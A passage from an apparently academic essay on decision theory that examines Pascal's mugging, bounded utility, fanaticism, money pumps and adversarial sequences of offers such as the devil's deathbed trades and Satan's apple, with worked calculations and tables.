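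Kosonen identifies another problem for people who rank outcomes by total wellbeing and cap utility. Suppose they can choose between a single coin toss that gives everyone either 100 extra happy days or none, and a guarantee of 49 extra happy days each. If we measure each person's interests by expected days, the toss is better for everyone, with 50 days against 49. But if utility levels off as the total rises, the guarantee can have the higher expected utility, even though it is worse for each person. Someone who shares Tarsney's view of the two starships would not count this against the guarantee.

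### Distance from the ceiling

The Egyptology objection applies here, since past happiness affects how close the world already is to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that life was just as good in the past, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations falsified the records to hide terrible suffering. One policy would benefit everyone alive if the official history is true. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, the world is so near the ceiling that benefiting everyone adds little utility, so the second policy may have the higher expected utility.

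Barrett gives a numerical example of a similar case. You are almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that you are the only one. You can choose either to add 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the world is big or to add one if it is small. With the utility function −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of people, the first option gains less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁰. The second gains a quarter of a unit with probability 10⁻¹⁸, which is worth far more in expectation. Bounded utility, which was meant to stop tiny probabilities from dominating, therefore favours a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of adding one life over a near-certain chance of adding 10⁶⁰.

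This function levels off very early, and a gentler curve would give a more sensible answer in this case. A defender could also cap the difference an action makes instead of the total value of the world. The conspiracy theory would then have no special importance, because how good the past was wouldn't affect what today's benefits are worth. But the argument from the distant planet shows that someone who does this must sometimes choose a stochastically dominated option.

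Being close to the ceiling also makes threats more effective. Suppose Pascal applies his earlier utility function to the whole world, which already contains 10¹² happy days, or about four months for everyone alive. One more happy day now adds only about 10⁻¹² units. The world is about one unit below the ceiling, so at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ no promise is worth more than about 10⁻¹⁶ units, and he refuses every offer. But if the mugger threatens to destroy everything, Pascal could lose almost a million units. At the same credence, his expected loss is about 10⁻¹⁰ units, a hundred times the value of the wallet, so he pays. Tarsney makes a similar point about human extinction. Someone with bounded utility who expects a very good future may give up a sure benefit now for a tiny reduction in the risk of losing that future.

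To handle threats of suffering, utility needs a floor as well as a ceiling, and the floor is harder to defend. Kosonen compares two options that depend on a coin toss. The first produces a large number of unhappy lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. The second produces far more unhappy lives on heads and gives two people lollipops on tails. If the unhappy lives in the first option already bring utility close to the floor, the second option has higher expected utility, because the extra lollipop outweighs all the extra misery. A defender can again distinguish value from utility, but would then have to justify taking an even chance of vast additional suffering for one more lollipop.

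Finally, Pascal may not be sure that there is a ceiling, and Beckstead and Thomas show that this doubt can undo the defence. Suppose he is 99.99% confident in a theory with bounded value, has 0.01% credence in an unbounded one, and weighs the two theories by expected utility. The unbounded theory then contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹⁶ × V to the value of paying, and the mugger need only promise 10,000 times as much as before. Pascal can prevent this by acting on the theory he thinks most likely instead of averaging the two, but he would then be ignoring a possibility because it is improbable.

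## When the adversary chooses the sequence of offers

An adversary who can make many attractive offers doesn't need an outrageous one. Beckstead and Thomas's example of a devil offering trades at a deathbed provides a single series of offers for testing the defences.

### Where each defence stops the devil

You start with a ticket for one more year of life. After k trades, you hold a ticket for 10ᵏ years that works with probability 0.999ᵏ, and if it fails you die that night. Its expected value is 10ᵏ × 0.999ᵏ = 9.99ᵏ years. Every trade multiplies this by 9.99, so someone who values each year equally has no best place to stop. *Tiny probabilities of great value* notes that anyone who makes all 50,000 trades passes up a better than 99% chance of ten billion years, which takes ten trades.

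The table shows how far different agents go if they compare each new ticket with the one they hold.

| Agent | Trades accepted | Chance that the last ticket works | Years if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values every year equally | All 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 10^(50,000) |
| Also squares every probability | All 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 10^(50,000) |
| Ignores chances below one in a million | 13,808 | 1 in a million | 10^(13,808) |
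| Utility rises with the logarithm of years | About 1,000 | 37% | 10^(1,000) |
| Gives less weight to larger prizes | 7 | 99.3% | 10 million |
| Has utility y/(y + 100) for y years | 5 | 99.5% | 100,000 |
| Insists on a certain good | 0 | 100% | 1 |

Squaring the probabilities, as in the earlier example of Buchak's theory, only lowers the multiplier from 9.99 to 9.98. Ignoring remote chances stops the trading, but only once the ticket's chance of working has fallen to the threshold. At Monton's threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, that would take 35,214 rounds. The discounter then refuses the next trade, but almost certainly dies that night anyway.

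A preference for certainty is a reason to refuse only the first trade, which offers a 99.9% chance of ten years in place of one certain year. Anyone who makes an exception for such a good bargain no longer holds anything certain, so the preference gives them no reason to refuse later trades. The weighted-linear agent from the earlier example, who gives less weight to prizes above a million days, does much better and stops after seven trades.

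The table omits two defences that don't help here. Lowering your credence as the promise grows has no effect, because Beckstead and Thomas stipulate that the tickets work as described. The opportunity-cost reply is to reject the long shot on offer in favour of a better one, but here the better one is always the devil's next ticket.

Bounded utility gives the most sensible result, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose the utility of y years is y/(y + c), so that c years are worth half the ceiling. The next ticket is better if

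0.999 × 10y/(10y + c) > y/(y + c), which simplifies to y < 899c

With c = 100, the agent stops after the fifth trade, when the ticket is first worth at least 89,900 years. Even with c = 10⁸⁰, the agent stops after 83 trades, with a 92% chance of survival.

But this devil's terms are generous. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and takes away only a tenth of a percent of the probability. A meaner devil might double the years and multiply the probability by 0.51. The agent with c = 100 would then stop after two trades, with a 26% chance of four years. The agent with c = 10⁸⁰ would accept 261 trades and end with a chance of survival below 10⁻⁷⁶. An agent accepts only trades that raise expected utility, so no series of trades can push the chance of survival below the utility of the first year divided by the ceiling. That limit is 1/101 when c = 100 but only about 10⁻⁸⁰ when c = 10⁸⁰, so a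 high ceiling protects the agent only if the devil's terms are generous.

A low ceiling also has a drawback, which Beckstead and Thomas show with a series of changes that each risk very little. A raffle has a 10% chance of activating a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but with a 1% chance of a malfunction in which it saves only 999. The next change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a malfunction to 998. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^(1,003) lives, and a malfunction saves nobody. If saving 1,000 lives brings an agent to more than 99% of the ceiling, this is worse for the agent than the original mechanism. The agent must therefore reject at least one change, although each one multiplies the usual number of lives saved by ten and at worst saves one fewer life.

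### The Lifespan Dilemma

The table also includes an agent who has unbounded utility but still stops trading. If utility rises with the logarithm of years, k trades give a utility of about k with probability 0.999ᵏ. Another trade is worth making only if 0.999 × (k + 1) is greater than k, so the agent stops when k reaches 999, because the utility of the devil's prizes grows too slowly to justify the added risk.

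Yudkowsky's Lifespan Dilemma, which he based on an argument by the computer engineer Wei Dai, uses prizes that grow much faster. You have an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. For a penny, a perfectly reliable being called Omega will raise your lifespan from L years to 10^L years and multiply your chance of survival by 0.999999, which reduces it to 79.99992%. Even the logarithm of your lifespan rises from ten billion to 10^(10^10). Omega then keeps offering the same trade for free. After about 2.3 billion trades, your chance of surviving the hour is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

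Omega now offers to restore your original 80% chance for another penny. Many people would gladly pay, and would then have what they started with, minus two pennies. To avoid this, they must either refuse one of the earlier trades or decline Omega's offer to reverse them. Yudkowsky admitted that the dilemma confused him.

### Choosing a number of trades

A forum post, *puzzles for some*, quotes a version of the deathbed story by the philosopher Tomi Francis in which you decide on all the trades at once by choosing how many of the devil's tickets to take. This removes the pressure of a fast-talking devil, but if you value each year equally, taking one more ticket would always be better.

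Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a similar case in which God lets you choose any finite lifespan. Picking a large number brings you close to the best you could do if your utility has a ceiling, but no number comes close if your utility rises in proportion to your lifespan. They conclude that in the second case we should stop asking which choice is rational and only rank choices as more or less rational, so that asking for two years is more rational than asking for one.

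In the deathbed case, even this ranking is a bad guide for anyone who isn't a fanatic, since it puts 50,000 trades above ten. A fanatic could also toss a fair coin after each trade and stop at the first heads. The probability of stopping after k trades is 1/2ᵏ, so that outcome adds (9.99/2)ᵏ, or almost 5ᵏ, years to the expected lifespan. The sum over all k is infinite, so the fanatic prefers this method to any fixed number of trades. But once the tosses have fixed a number, the fanatic will want to toss again.

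### Waiting for a better offer

According to the opportunity-cost reply, Pascal should keep his wallet for a more plausible mugger, but the reply sets no limit on how long he should wait. In Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*, a tailor comes to collect two thousand pounds from a professor. The professor offers, as he has many times before, to double the debt if the tailor will wait another year. The tailor agrees, and the professor explains afterwards that he will never have to pay.

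Pascal could end up in the tailor's position. Suppose that each day's offer has ten times the expected value of the last, and that he has a 99% chance of still having his wallet tomorrow. Waiting a day is then worth 9.9 times as much as paying now, so he never pays. He never gives the wallet to a mugger, but he also never gives it to charity or spends the money on a happy day. An adversary who only wanted to keep the money from a rival could promise Pascal a steady supply of better opportunities. Arntzenius and colleagues mention a similar, realistic problem, which is deciding when to terminate a charitable trust.

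If the offers don't keep improving, Pascal can work out a price at which to stop waiting. Suppose each day's offer has a 90% chance of being worth 100 units and a 10% chance of being worth 10,000, and he again has a 99% chance of keeping his wallet until the next day. Let R be the value of waiting. If R is above 100, he will refuse the poorer offers, so

R = 0.99 × (0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × R), which gives R ≈ 9,083

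Pascal should pay the first person whose offer is worth more than 9,083 units. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, a mugger can pass this test by promising 10²⁰ happy days. Pascal's willingness to wait only increases how much a mugger must promise, as a fixed alternative did. He can resist every promise only if waiting gives him a better chance of each prize than paying does. If that remains true every day, he will wait forever.

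Beckstead and Thomas describe a society in this position. They argue that a fanatic should prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. In their example, our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that an infinite payoff is impossible. They can use their resources to build a utopia or to look for a way to achieve the infinite payoff. If they are fanatics, they will probably keep looking, becoming ever more certain that they will fail but never certain enough to stop.

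### Ten million ignored risks

Someone who ignores small chances can also lose to an adversary who never promises anything large. Suppose Pascal ignores every chance below one in a million. A man offers him a penny to press a button that has a one in ten million chance of killing him. Pascal treats the risk as zero and presses it. The man has ten million such buttons, each with an independent risk, and he offers them one at a time. If Pascal presses them all, his chance of surviving is

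(1 − 10⁻⁷)^(10,000,000) ≈ 0.37

He has accepted a 63% chance of death for at most $100,000, although each risk was small enough for him to ignore. Someone who valued their life at $10 million and didn't ignore small risks would want a dollar for each button instead of a penny.

Pascal can add up the risks before deciding only if he knows how many offers are coming. If he knows there will be ten million buttons, he can treat them as a single 63% risk and refuse. But the adversary doesn't have to tell him. Each time Pascal survives, the earlier risks are over, and the only risk he knows he faces is again one in ten million.

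He could instead keep a running total and stop when it reaches one in a million, after ten buttons. He then needs to decide which risks to include and when to start again from zero. If he starts again every morning, the man can come back every morning. If he includes every risk he runs, ordinary life would use up the whole allowance in less than 15 minutes, at Buffon's figure of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each day. After that, Pascal could no longer ignore any risk.

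### Whether repeated mugging is a money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent worse off than making none. If Pascal hands over his wallet every day for 30 years, he gives up about 11,000 happy days for about a one in a trillion chance of ever receiving a prize. This is not strictly a money pump, because he could still receive a prize that leaves him better off.

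*Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (Rabinowicz, 2006) sets a stricter standard for such arguments. The victim must be guaranteed to lose, and the bookie must know no more than the victim does. Repeated mugging meets neither condition. Pascal's loss is very likely but not guaranteed, and by his own standards each payment brings an expected surplus of 99 units. The mugger also knows that he is lying, and Pascal doesn't. Anyone can lose money to someone with better information, so the loss doesn't show that Pascal's preferences are inconsistent.

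The devil's trades don't money-pump a fanatic either, because the fanatic thinks the last ticket is the best and would refuse to exchange it for the original year. Likewise, a fanatic who has reached a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of survival in the Lifespan Dilemma won't pay Omega the second penny.

The person who does pay it has cyclic preferences, because they like every trade but prefer the start to the end. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that such a person can be exploited even if they foresee where the trades lead. An earlier pump worked against agents who reason backwards from the last choice, but it assumed that they would keep trusting their own rationality even after an irrational move. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this assumption by using a series in which backward reasoning always recommends a move that ends the series.

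According to Kosonen, people who discount small probabilities are at risk from money pumps because they violate continuity and independence. Independence is the principle that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect shouldn't change which is better. This risk would be a strong argument for fanaticism if fanatics were safe from money pumps.

### A pump for fanatics

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) uses the St. Petersburg game to show that fanatics aren't safe. Lin values every dollar equally, however many she has, and she owns ticket A for a St. Petersburg game with prizes in dollars. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, although it can pay only a finite sum.

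A seller offers to tell Lin what ticket A has won and then let her pay $100 to exchange it for ticket B, which has the same odds in a separate game. If A has won $16, she will accept, because B is worth more to her than $116, and she will also accept if A has won a billion dollars. She is therefore certain to end up with B minus $100. Before she hears A's result, that is worse than keeping A, because it offers the same chances with $100 less. Once B's result is known, the seller can repeat the offer with ticket C.

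B may win more than A did, so the exchange doesn't leave Lin worse off in every possible case. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a variant in which the loss is guaranteed. Two tickets are each worth some power of two in dollars, starting from $1. Whatever one of them is worth, the other is worth twice as much with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7, except that if one is worth $1, the other is worth $2. If the first is worth x dollars, and x is more than 1, the expected value of the other is

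(3/7 × 2x) + (4/7 × x/2) = 8x/7

Two friends who share their winnings sit in separate rooms. One learns the value of the first ticket and can pay a cent to receive the value of the second minus the value of the first. The other learns the value of the second ticket and can pay a cent for the reverse exchange. Each has an expected gain of at least 28 cents, so each pays. The two exchanges cancel out, so the friends lose two cents in total whatever the tickets are worth.

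This is possible only because each ticket has an infinite expected value before anyone learns anything. If the expected values were finite, the tickets couldn't each be expected to beat the other.

### The sure-thing principle with infinitely many answers

Russell and Isaacs extend Savage's sure-thing principle to questions with infinitely many possible answers and show that Lin violates it. She would prefer B whatever she learned about A's winnings, so the extended principle requires her to prefer B now. But she would also prefer A whatever she learned about B's winnings, so the principle requires her to prefer A now too, and she can't prefer each to the other.

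A fanatic might accept the principle for finitely many answers and reject it for infinitely many, as Russell's argument about ancient history allows. Russell and Isaacs reply that the usual reasons for the finite principle apply equally to the infinite one. People who violate either version can end up with an option plainly worse than another they could have had, and can foresee that they will regret their choices. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also quite ordinary, such as what you will see when you look out of the window.

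The problem extends beyond people who maximise expected value. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatic can construct a similar game. For any payoff x₀, fanaticism implies that some payoff x₁ is so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x₀ for certain. Some x₂ is so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble that gives xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ for every n ≥ 1 is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ alone, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. The gamble is therefore better than each of its possible results, which is the only property the seller's scheme requires.

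An agent with bounded utility values some outcomes of the St. Petersburg game more than the game itself, and will keep those winnings if offered another play in exchange. So will an agent who discounts small probabilities. At Monton's threshold the game is worth about 50 units, so a player who has won 64 won't trade the winnings for another ticket.

The seller doesn't have to own a St. Petersburg game. Beckstead and Thomas argue that fanatics are likely to prefer any chance of playing one, however small, to any finite good. If a mugger did deliver a prize to a fanatical Pascal, the mugger could get it back by promising Pascal such a game.

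### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

Lin might do better if she thought ahead. A myopic chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and chooses the best option given that prediction. A resolute chooser settles on a plan and follows it even if she later prefers something else.

Russell and Isaacs also let Lin pay the seller $50 to go away before he reveals what A has won.

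| Way of choosing | What Lin does | What she has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Hears the result, planning to keep A, then swaps | B minus $100 |
| Sophisticated | Pays to avoid hearing the result | A minus $50 |
| Resolute | Hears the result and keeps A | A |

The sophisticated Lin knows that she will swap if she hears the result, and A minus $50 is better than B minus $100. So she pays $50 to avoid learning a true result that she could hear for free. This leaves her $50 worse off in every case than if she had listened and kept A.

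Foresight does help in another of their examples. Someone across town offers Lin ticket B and $100 in exchange for ticket A, and the taxi ride costs $50. The myopic Lin makes the trip, but when she arrives she learns that B has won only $16, so she goes home with ticket A, $50 poorer. The sophisticated Lin would have predicted that she would end up keeping ticket A, and stayed at home. A seller who can choose the order of events will therefore use different approaches with myopic and sophisticated customers.

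Only the resolute Lin avoids both losses. But Russell and Isaacs regard resolute choice as "giving up", because decision theory then guides her only once, when she chooses the plan. If A turns out to have won $2, she must keep the $2 and refuse a ticket she values above any sum of money. A defender of resolute choice can answer that she knew this when she made the plan and that every other way of choosing costs her money. Whether it can be rational to follow such a plan also matters for policies that an agent adopts before meeting a mugger.

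At the deathbed, these differences matter to someone with cyclic preferences but not much to fanatics, who prefer the last ticket to the first. Suppose you prefer a later ticket to an earlier one if they are at most 1,000 trades apart, and the earlier one if they are further apart. The devil announces 50,000 offers and says that your first refusal will end the trading. If you are myopic, you accept every offer.

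If you are sophisticated, you reason backwards. From any of the 1,000 tickets before the last, you would continue to the end, but at ticket 48,999 you would stop, because the last ticket is 1,001 trades away. The same reasoning gives another stopping point 1,001 trades earlier, then another, until you reach ticket 951. You stop there, with about a 39% chance of survival. If the devil had announced 50,050 offers, you would have stopped at ticket 0 and kept your single year. The devil can therefore influence where you stop by changing the total number of offers, although you will never reach the last ones.

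A resolute chooser could decide to make ten trades and then stop. But it is hard to explain why they should refuse the eleventh when it is offered, since it looks as good as the tenth did.

### Satan's apple

It is hard to tell whether the agent's preferences or the situation is at fault in such cases. Arntzenius and colleagues blame the situation, and their main example is an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many pieces as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to get as much of the apple as possible.

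Satan tells Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she is going to take only finitely many other pieces, she can take this one too and get more apple without being expelled. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway, and taking this one still gets her more apple. So she does better to take this piece, whatever she does about the others. The same is true of every piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled from the Garden.

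If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues think she should reject Satan's argument. Her options are whole sets of pieces, and taking every piece is worse than taking none. No finite set is best, since she could always add another piece. They conclude more generally that when there are infinitely many offers, an agent may rationally refuse some even if each is worth accepting whatever the agent does about the others.

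The outcome is different if she decides piece by piece, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. A plan she remains free to abandon doesn't help, because after the millionth piece she will have just as good a reason to take another. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself and believes that her present choice has no effect on her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. She loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, and they don't consider that inability irrational.

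To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles deciding for Eve. Each decides about one piece and cares only about her interests. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should advise her to take piece 37. If the advisers think alike, his refusal may be evidence that the others will refuse too, but Arntzenius and colleagues don't count this as a reason to refuse because they hold that only the effects of a choice matter.

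The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that the binding has to be extremely reliable. Suppose Eve has resolved to stop, but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece anyway. Because these small risks add up over infinitely many pieces, as they did with Pascal's buttons, she is practically certain to take infinitely many.

Eve's utility doesn't need to be unbounded, since there is only one apple. A ceiling on utility therefore doesn't protect an agent from every infinite series. With unbounded utility, the trap can consist entirely of bets. In an example that Arntzenius and colleagues take from the philosopher Vann McGee, someone will toss a coin until it lands tails, and offers these bets beforehand:

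| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | −$10 | +$21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | −$22 | +$45 |

The list continues in the same way forever, and bet 1 also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails. Every bet has a positive expected value. Bet 2, for example, is worth (1/4 × 9) − (1/2 × 4) = $0.25. The first n bets together are worth 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, which rises towards $2. But someone who accepts all of them loses $1 no matter when the first tails comes, because each win is a dollar less than the loss on the next bet.

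Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this kind of jump a discontinuity at infinity. The choices in the series keep getting better, but the choice they approach is much worse. They note that such agents are vulnerable to a money pump although their preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that money-pump arguments are invalid if neither binding nor a better account of deliberation solves the problem. That would weaken the case against both fanatics and people who discount small probabilities.

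Russell and Isaacs deny that these infinite series excuse Lin. Eve can be forgiven for choosing a set of pieces that is worse than another, because every set is worse than some other. Lin, however, has only three possible plans, and no other plan beats keeping A after hearing the result. Arntzenius and colleagues could say that each of her choices was rational when she made it and that she merely lacked the power to bind herself. Russell and Isaacs answer that this excuse has nothing to do with infinity, since it would equally excuse people who violate the ordinary sure-thing principle and lose money in finite cases.

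Even so, Russell and Isaacs aren't sure that Lin's preferences are irrational. They quote McGee's complaint that if utility had to be bounded, you would have to be willing to trade a thousand years of happiness, starting at some future date, for a Snickers bar today. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any nonzero chance of extending his life, provided the extension was long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they require unbounded utility, so a seller of St. Petersburg tickets could exploit him.

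Being able to make a binding commitment helps a fanatic very little in the deathbed case. The devil's series has the same discontinuity, because each additional trade increases the expected years of life, but accepting infinitely many means certain death. The fanatic can avoid certain death by committing to a finite number of trades. However, committing to a million leaves about a 3 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ chance of surviving the night, and the fanatic would still prefer to make one more trade.

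## When the manipulator sets the menu

The devil at the deathbed would sell the same tickets to anyone, but other adversaries study their victims and tailor the offer to them, as the gang of muggers does in Russell's dialogue between Pascal and Arnauld. A manipulator can also exploit the victim's reputation or a prediction of their choice.

### Planning around your own mistakes

In Russell's dialogue, Pascal expects to meet another mugger tomorrow and decides today how to respond. He will look the mugger over, estimate the probability that he is honest, and hear an offer whose expected value, at that probability, exceeds the value of the wallet. If Pascal judges the evidence correctly, accepting every such offer is the plan with the highest expected utility, and he is ready to bind himself to whatever plan he chooses. Arnauld asks how sure he is of judging correctly. It is easy to misjudge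 probabilities this small by a factor of a thousand. A promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is worth 100 units at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ but only a tenth of a unit at 10⁻¹⁹.

Let e be Pascal's estimate when he meets the mugger, and suppose the mugger promises c/e days, so that the offer always seems to be worth c units. To Pascal as he plans today, it is worth

c × E/e

where E is the average probability that the evidence would really support, given that his estimate comes out as e.

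Arnauld starts with two equally common types of mugger. The evidence supports a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ that a mugger of the first type is honest, and 10⁻²⁰ that a mugger of the second type is. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his guess is no better than a coin toss, and E is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whatever he guesses. The mugger offers a 50% return, so c is 1.5.

| Pascal's guess | Days promised | What the offer seems worth | What it is worth to Pascal as he plans |
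|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | about 7,500 |

The wallet is worth one unit, so Pascal should plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest to him and pay the ones who seem less so, which he finds bizarre.

This happens because the mugger tailors the prize to Pascal's impression of him. If every mugger promised the same number of days, looking more honest would never count against him. Here, the mugger promises 10,000 times as much when he makes a bad impression, and since Pascal's impressions are uninformative, the prize is no less likely to arrive.

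Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his credence at 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The mugger would then base the promise on that figure, so E would equal e, the offer would really be worth 1.5 units, and Pascal should accept it from everyone. Arnauld grants this for the simple case. But a real person has some ability to judge character, ought to adjust their credence somewhat after meeting the mugger, and may adjust it by the wrong amount. Planning can therefore protect Pascal only from errors he expects to make but not correct, because once he corrects an error, the mugger tailors the offer to the corrected figure.

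Even then, the protection is weak. If the mugger offers the usual hundredfold return instead of 50%, the offer is worth 50 units after the high guess, and Pascal should pay whichever way he guesses.

### Errors in orders of magnitude

In Russell's second model, Pascal's estimates carry some information. The model uses log odds, the base-ten logarithm of p/(1 − p). For tiny probabilities this is almost equal to the logarithm of p, so a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ has log odds of about −16. Before Pascal meets the mugger, his uncertainty about the correct log odds follows a normal distribution with a mean of −16 and a standard deviation of 2, so he is about 95% sure that the correct probability lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹². His estimate will differ from the correct log odds by a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, so he is as likely to guess ten times too high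 as ten times too low.

Suppose his estimate is 10ˣ. As in Karnofsky's calculation, Bayes' rule weights each figure by one divided by its variance, which is 1/4 for the prior and 1/9 for the estimate. The estimate therefore gets 4/13 of the total weight, and the mean and variance of the correct log odds are

m = −16 + (4/13)(x + 16)

v = 1/(1/4 + 1/9) = 36/13 ≈ 2.77

Pascal needs the average probability, which is higher than 10ᵐ because a step up in order of magnitude adds more than a step down takes away. The average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴, for example, is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. For a normal curve, the correction adds half the natural logarithm of 10, or about 1.15, times the variance:

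E = 10^(m + 1.15v) ≈ 10^(m + 3.19)

| Pascal's estimate e | Average correct probability E | How to adjust the offer's apparent value | Adjustment in Russell's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | divide by 9 | divide by about 5,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | multiply by 2.6 | divide by 225 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | multiply by 900,000 | multiply by about 1,500 |

The adjustments in Russell's draft don't follow from its stated assumptions. They fit a variance of 13/36 instead of the correct 36/13, so the calculation probably used the reciprocal by mistake. Arnauld tells Pascal that after an estimate of 10⁻¹² he should plan to resist a hundredfold return. But with the correct variance, that offer is worth about 260 units, and Pascal should plan to accept it.

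A little algebra shows when planning makes Pascal more cautious. Let P be the average probability before he forms any estimate, which is 10^(−16 + 1.15 × 4), or about 4 × 10⁻¹². Then

E/e = (P/e)^(9/13)

Pascal should mark an offer down if his estimate is above P and mark it up if his estimate is below P. In this model, only about one estimate in ten is above P. He would turn down a hundredfold return only if his estimate were above 3 × 10⁻⁹, which happens about 2% of the time.

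Errors that are symmetrical in log odds are lopsided on the ordinary probability scale, so for any given correct probability, Pascal's estimates will be too high on average. This is why Arnauld hoped for more. But in the alley Pascal knows his estimate, not the correct probability, and the same lopsidedness raises the average of the correct probabilities that could have produced that estimate.

Larger random errors would make little difference. However unreliable Pascal is, E never falls below P when his estimate is above P, so after an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ he should never divide the value of an offer by more than 25. A consistent habit of overestimating would reduce the offer's value further, but each order of magnitude of overestimation only halves it. To justify refusing a hundredfold return after an estimate of 10⁻¹², he would have to overestimate by nearly eight orders of magnitude on average.

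The mugger can also adapt. Because E is always above zero, he can overcome any discount by offering a higher return, as Arnauld admits. And if he learns that Pascal pays people who look especially dishonest, he can put on a false beard to look the part. Pascal would then have to reconsider what a suspicious appearance is evidence of.

The correction may be more useful to the donors in Arnauld's example, who choose between bednets and a speculative project by estimating how much good each would do. If they have overestimated the project's chance of success by a factor of nine, correcting the estimate may lead them to choose the bednets, because nobody will raise the project's prize to compensate.

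### What a tailored offer reveals

When the mugger asks for his victim's credence before naming a reward, the question is some evidence that he is lying. Someone who wanted a wallet and could deliver any number of happy days could simply make a generous offer without asking. A liar who wants to promise no more than necessary has to learn the victim's credence first.

Pascal can benefit from this evidence only if the mugger can't respond to it. Suppose Pascal thinks liars are 1,000 times as likely as genuine Operators to fit the prize to the victim's credence. If he gives his credence as 10⁻¹⁶ and notices the trick only after the mugger has promised 10¹⁸ days, his credence falls to about 10⁻¹⁹. The offer is now worth a tenth of a unit, and he refuses. But the mugger can add three zeros to his promise. If Pascal expects the trick, he will give his credence as 10⁻¹⁹ at the start, and the mugger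 will offer 10²¹ days. Raising the promise stops working only if each increase lowers Pascal's credence in proportion, which requires a prior that penalises large promises.

Keeping his credence secret wouldn't help Pascal either, because the mugger can skip the question and promise 3↑↑↑↑3 days, which is enough for any credence a person is likely to have in mind. Lying also fails. If Pascal claims a credence of one in 1,000, the mugger will promise 100,000 days, for an expected hundredfold return. That offer is worth almost nothing at Pascal's real credence of 10⁻¹⁶, so he refuses, and the mugger learns that he has to promise more.

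### A reputation for paying

Once Pascal has paid one mugger, others may hear of it and try the same. An onlooker would see this as the obvious reason not to pay, but by Pascal's own standards, more muggings are bad only if the new offers are worth less than what he gives up for them.

A reputation for paying may well attract liars in particular. Suppose Pascal becomes famous and 1,000 times as many liars approach him, while genuine Operators, who have little need for money, come no more often than before. His credence in each stranger should fall from 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁹. If he keeps paying for promises of 10¹⁸ days, he gives up one unit each time for an expected return of a tenth of a unit, so he would do better to refuse everyone.

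But Pascal would do even better to lower his credence and accept only the offers that are still worth more than his wallet. Compared with that policy, refusing every offer gives up expected value. Refusing them all makes sense by his own standards if he knows he won't lower his credence enough, or if the muggers can't raise their promises enough to offset the lower credence.

Wilkinson's paper defends fanaticism, but Wilkinson thought an expected value maximiser could probably still avoid the mugging. In an online discussion of the paper, Wilkinson pointed out that a mugging requires another agent who interacts with you strategically to get what they want, and suggested that a richer decision rule for such interactions might block it. This was speculation, and Wilkinson made no concrete proposal.

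For offers, strategic reasoning seems to favour hard bargaining over refusal. Suppose everyone knows that Pascal turns down any offer worth less than a million units to him. Muggers will then promise a million units, since a liar can make a larger promise just as easily and a being with unlimited powers can keep one with little extra effort. A minimum of a billion would be better for Pascal. Whatever minimum he sets, a higher one would be better still, but if he refuses every offer, he gets nothing.

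A mugger who promises enough could ask a fanatic for much more than a wallet, such as a house, a year's labour, or control over every decision the fanatic will ever make. Pascal has a special reason to hesitate before giving up control, because he would lose the chance to accept better offers later. This is the opportunity-cost reply applied to his future choices instead of his money. The reply works only if keeping control gives him at least as good a chance of a vast prize as giving it up.

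### Threats and deterrence

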